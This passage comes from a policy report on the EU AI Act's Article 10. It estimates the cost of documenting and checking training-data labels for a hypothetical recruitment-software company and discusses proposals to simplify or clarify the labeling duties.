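The software can fill in every column except the last. From 10,000 such histories, the company could calculate agreement between annotators, count how many labels reviewers changed, and list every application that still has a label from version 1.2. It could then copy these figures into its technical documentation and update them whenever the labels change.

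Rebuilding the same information for an audit takes far longer, as the bank employee's "detective work" in the Amsterdam interviews showed. If the nursing-software company had saved only the final labels, it would know that application 4812 was "suitable", but not that two people had disagreed or that a rule had changed. *TechOps* recommends saving each version of the documentation as a fixed record so that a company can reconstruct past results. It also warns that poor early oversight can lead to "costly retrofitting".

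Few companies seem to work this way, since nobody in Lai and colleagues' survey reported collecting evidence automatically.

Even an accurate log can record wrong labels. Annotators in a hurry may also leave the reason blank or pick the first option in a menu, so it would be better to require a reason only when someone overrules a label or changes a rule. The log also contains personal data, because it shows how fast each annotator works. The company can replace names with codes and restrict access, but it should decide how to handle this data before labeling starts.

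### What would it cost?

A cost estimate of about €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system is sometimes attributed to the Commission. Its origin is unclear, so it is a poor basis for a budget. It also doesn't list labeling costs separately.

A rough calculation for the nursing-software company is more useful. Suppose that an hour of staff time costs €40 and that the company would pay for the first round of labeling in any case. The additional work might be:

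| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and try out a guideline | 40 | €1,600 |
| Label 1,000 applications a second time, at one minute each | 17 | €670 |
| Have two senior recruiters check 400 labels, at five minutes each | 67 | €2,670 |
| Compare labels across groups of applicants | 20 | €800 |
| Describe the labeling in the technical documentation | 40 | €1,600 |
| Total | about 183 | about €7,300 |

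These hours are assumptions. A careful company would do some of this work even without the Act, because wrong labels make its product worse. For such a company, the extra work could be little more than the 40 hours of writing.

Missing records could nearly double the cost. If the company couldn't tell which rules its annotators had followed and decided to relabel all 10,000 applications, it would need another 167 hours, or about €6,700.

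Labeling data for other products would cost much more. Some of the coronary images described in the Dutch hospital interviews took about half an hour each to label. If a specialist costs €100 an hour, a second label for 100 images would cost €5,000, and relabeling 1,000 would cost €50,000. An average across all high-risk systems would be of little use to either company.

Some costs also don't depend on company size. A labeling guideline for 1,000 applications takes about as long to write as one for 100,000, so small firms pay more per label. The Act's simplified documentation form for smaller companies could save some writing time, but not the time experts need to check labels.

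### Is Article 10 too vague or too demanding?

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil-society groups in September and October 2025. Participants broadly supported the Act's aims, but complaints included redundant documentation, high costs and a disproportionate burden on small firms. The reactions described included avoiding high-risk products and deliberately not complying. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have given companies more weight.

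The study proposes several changes to Article 10, two of which concern sensitive data. Hacker and colleagues wanted providers of all AI systems to be able to use such data to correct bias, and to start before the high-risk duties apply. The 2026 amendment largely did this through Article 4a. Hacker and colleagues also wanted the Act to state clearly that the exception for sensitive data doesn't replace the ordinary legal basis the GDPR requires.

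Another proposal, from Hacker and colleagues, is to give Article 10 its own quality criteria for data collection that falls outside the discrimination law mentioned in Article 10(2)(f). According to the study, EU discrimination law covers preparatory steps only if they have a concrete link to a protected activity such as hiring, a decisive influence on the outcome and enough publicity. Collecting data for a general-purpose model will often fail that test. The new criteria would change little for the nursing-software company, which collects its data specifically for recruitment.

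Their most important proposal for labels would let providers correct bias after training, by adjusting the model's outputs, if that works better than changing the data. The Act's phrase "appropriate measures" may already allow this, but providers can't be sure because Article 10(2) is about data practices.

Suppose 30 of 100 applicants with career gaps are suitable, but recruiters marked only 21 of them "suitable". The company could lower the score that applicants with gaps need for an interview until the software selects 30. The number would be right, but the model would still rank applicants by the recruiters' preferences, so some of the nine extra people might be unsuitable. To find out, the company would need better labels for its test set. Adjusting outputs could therefore save it from relabeling 8,000 training applications, but it would still have to relabel the 1,000 test applications.

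Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time. That is mostly fair for labels, since the amendments left the error clause as vague as before. But "cosmetic" is too strong, because more organisations can now use sensitive data to look for bias, and machinery is no longer directly within Article 10's scope.

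There is a good case for keeping the duties open-ended. A legal limit of, say, 3% wrong labels would be too generous for labels anyone can check, such as whether a licence has expired, and could be impossible to meet for blurred medical images. It would also give providers a reason to keep their guidelines vague. Methods change quickly, too. If lawmakers had required two human annotators per item in 2021, providers couldn't now rely on a language model alone for tasks where it makes fewer errors than people do.

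Standards can also clarify some of the Act's wording without a new law. Hacker and colleagues would amend Article 15's requirement of "accuracy", because a system that classifies every patient as healthy can be 99% accurate if the disease is rare. But in its 2025 request, the Commission already tells the standards bodies to understand accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task, and not to confuse it with statistical accuracy.

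This defence is much weaker while the standards are missing, because each provider has to guess what the open wording requires. Some of the open questions are also about fairness, such as how large a difference between older and younger applicants is acceptable. *Standardised bias?* casts doubt on whether standards bodies have the ability or the legitimacy to answer such questions. The drafting process is also hard to follow from outside. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness. Outsiders do have some influence, though, since European trade unions were able to comment on an early draft of the bias standard.

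The best compromise is probably to make providers measure label errors without setting a maximum error rate. The dataset standard could require them to check a random sample of labels and report the error rate for each class, the sample size, who did the checking and which rules they used. Providers could still argue that a particular error rate was acceptable for their product, but authorities would have comparable figures for judging that argument. In the nursing example, this check takes the most time of any item in the table, at 67 hours.
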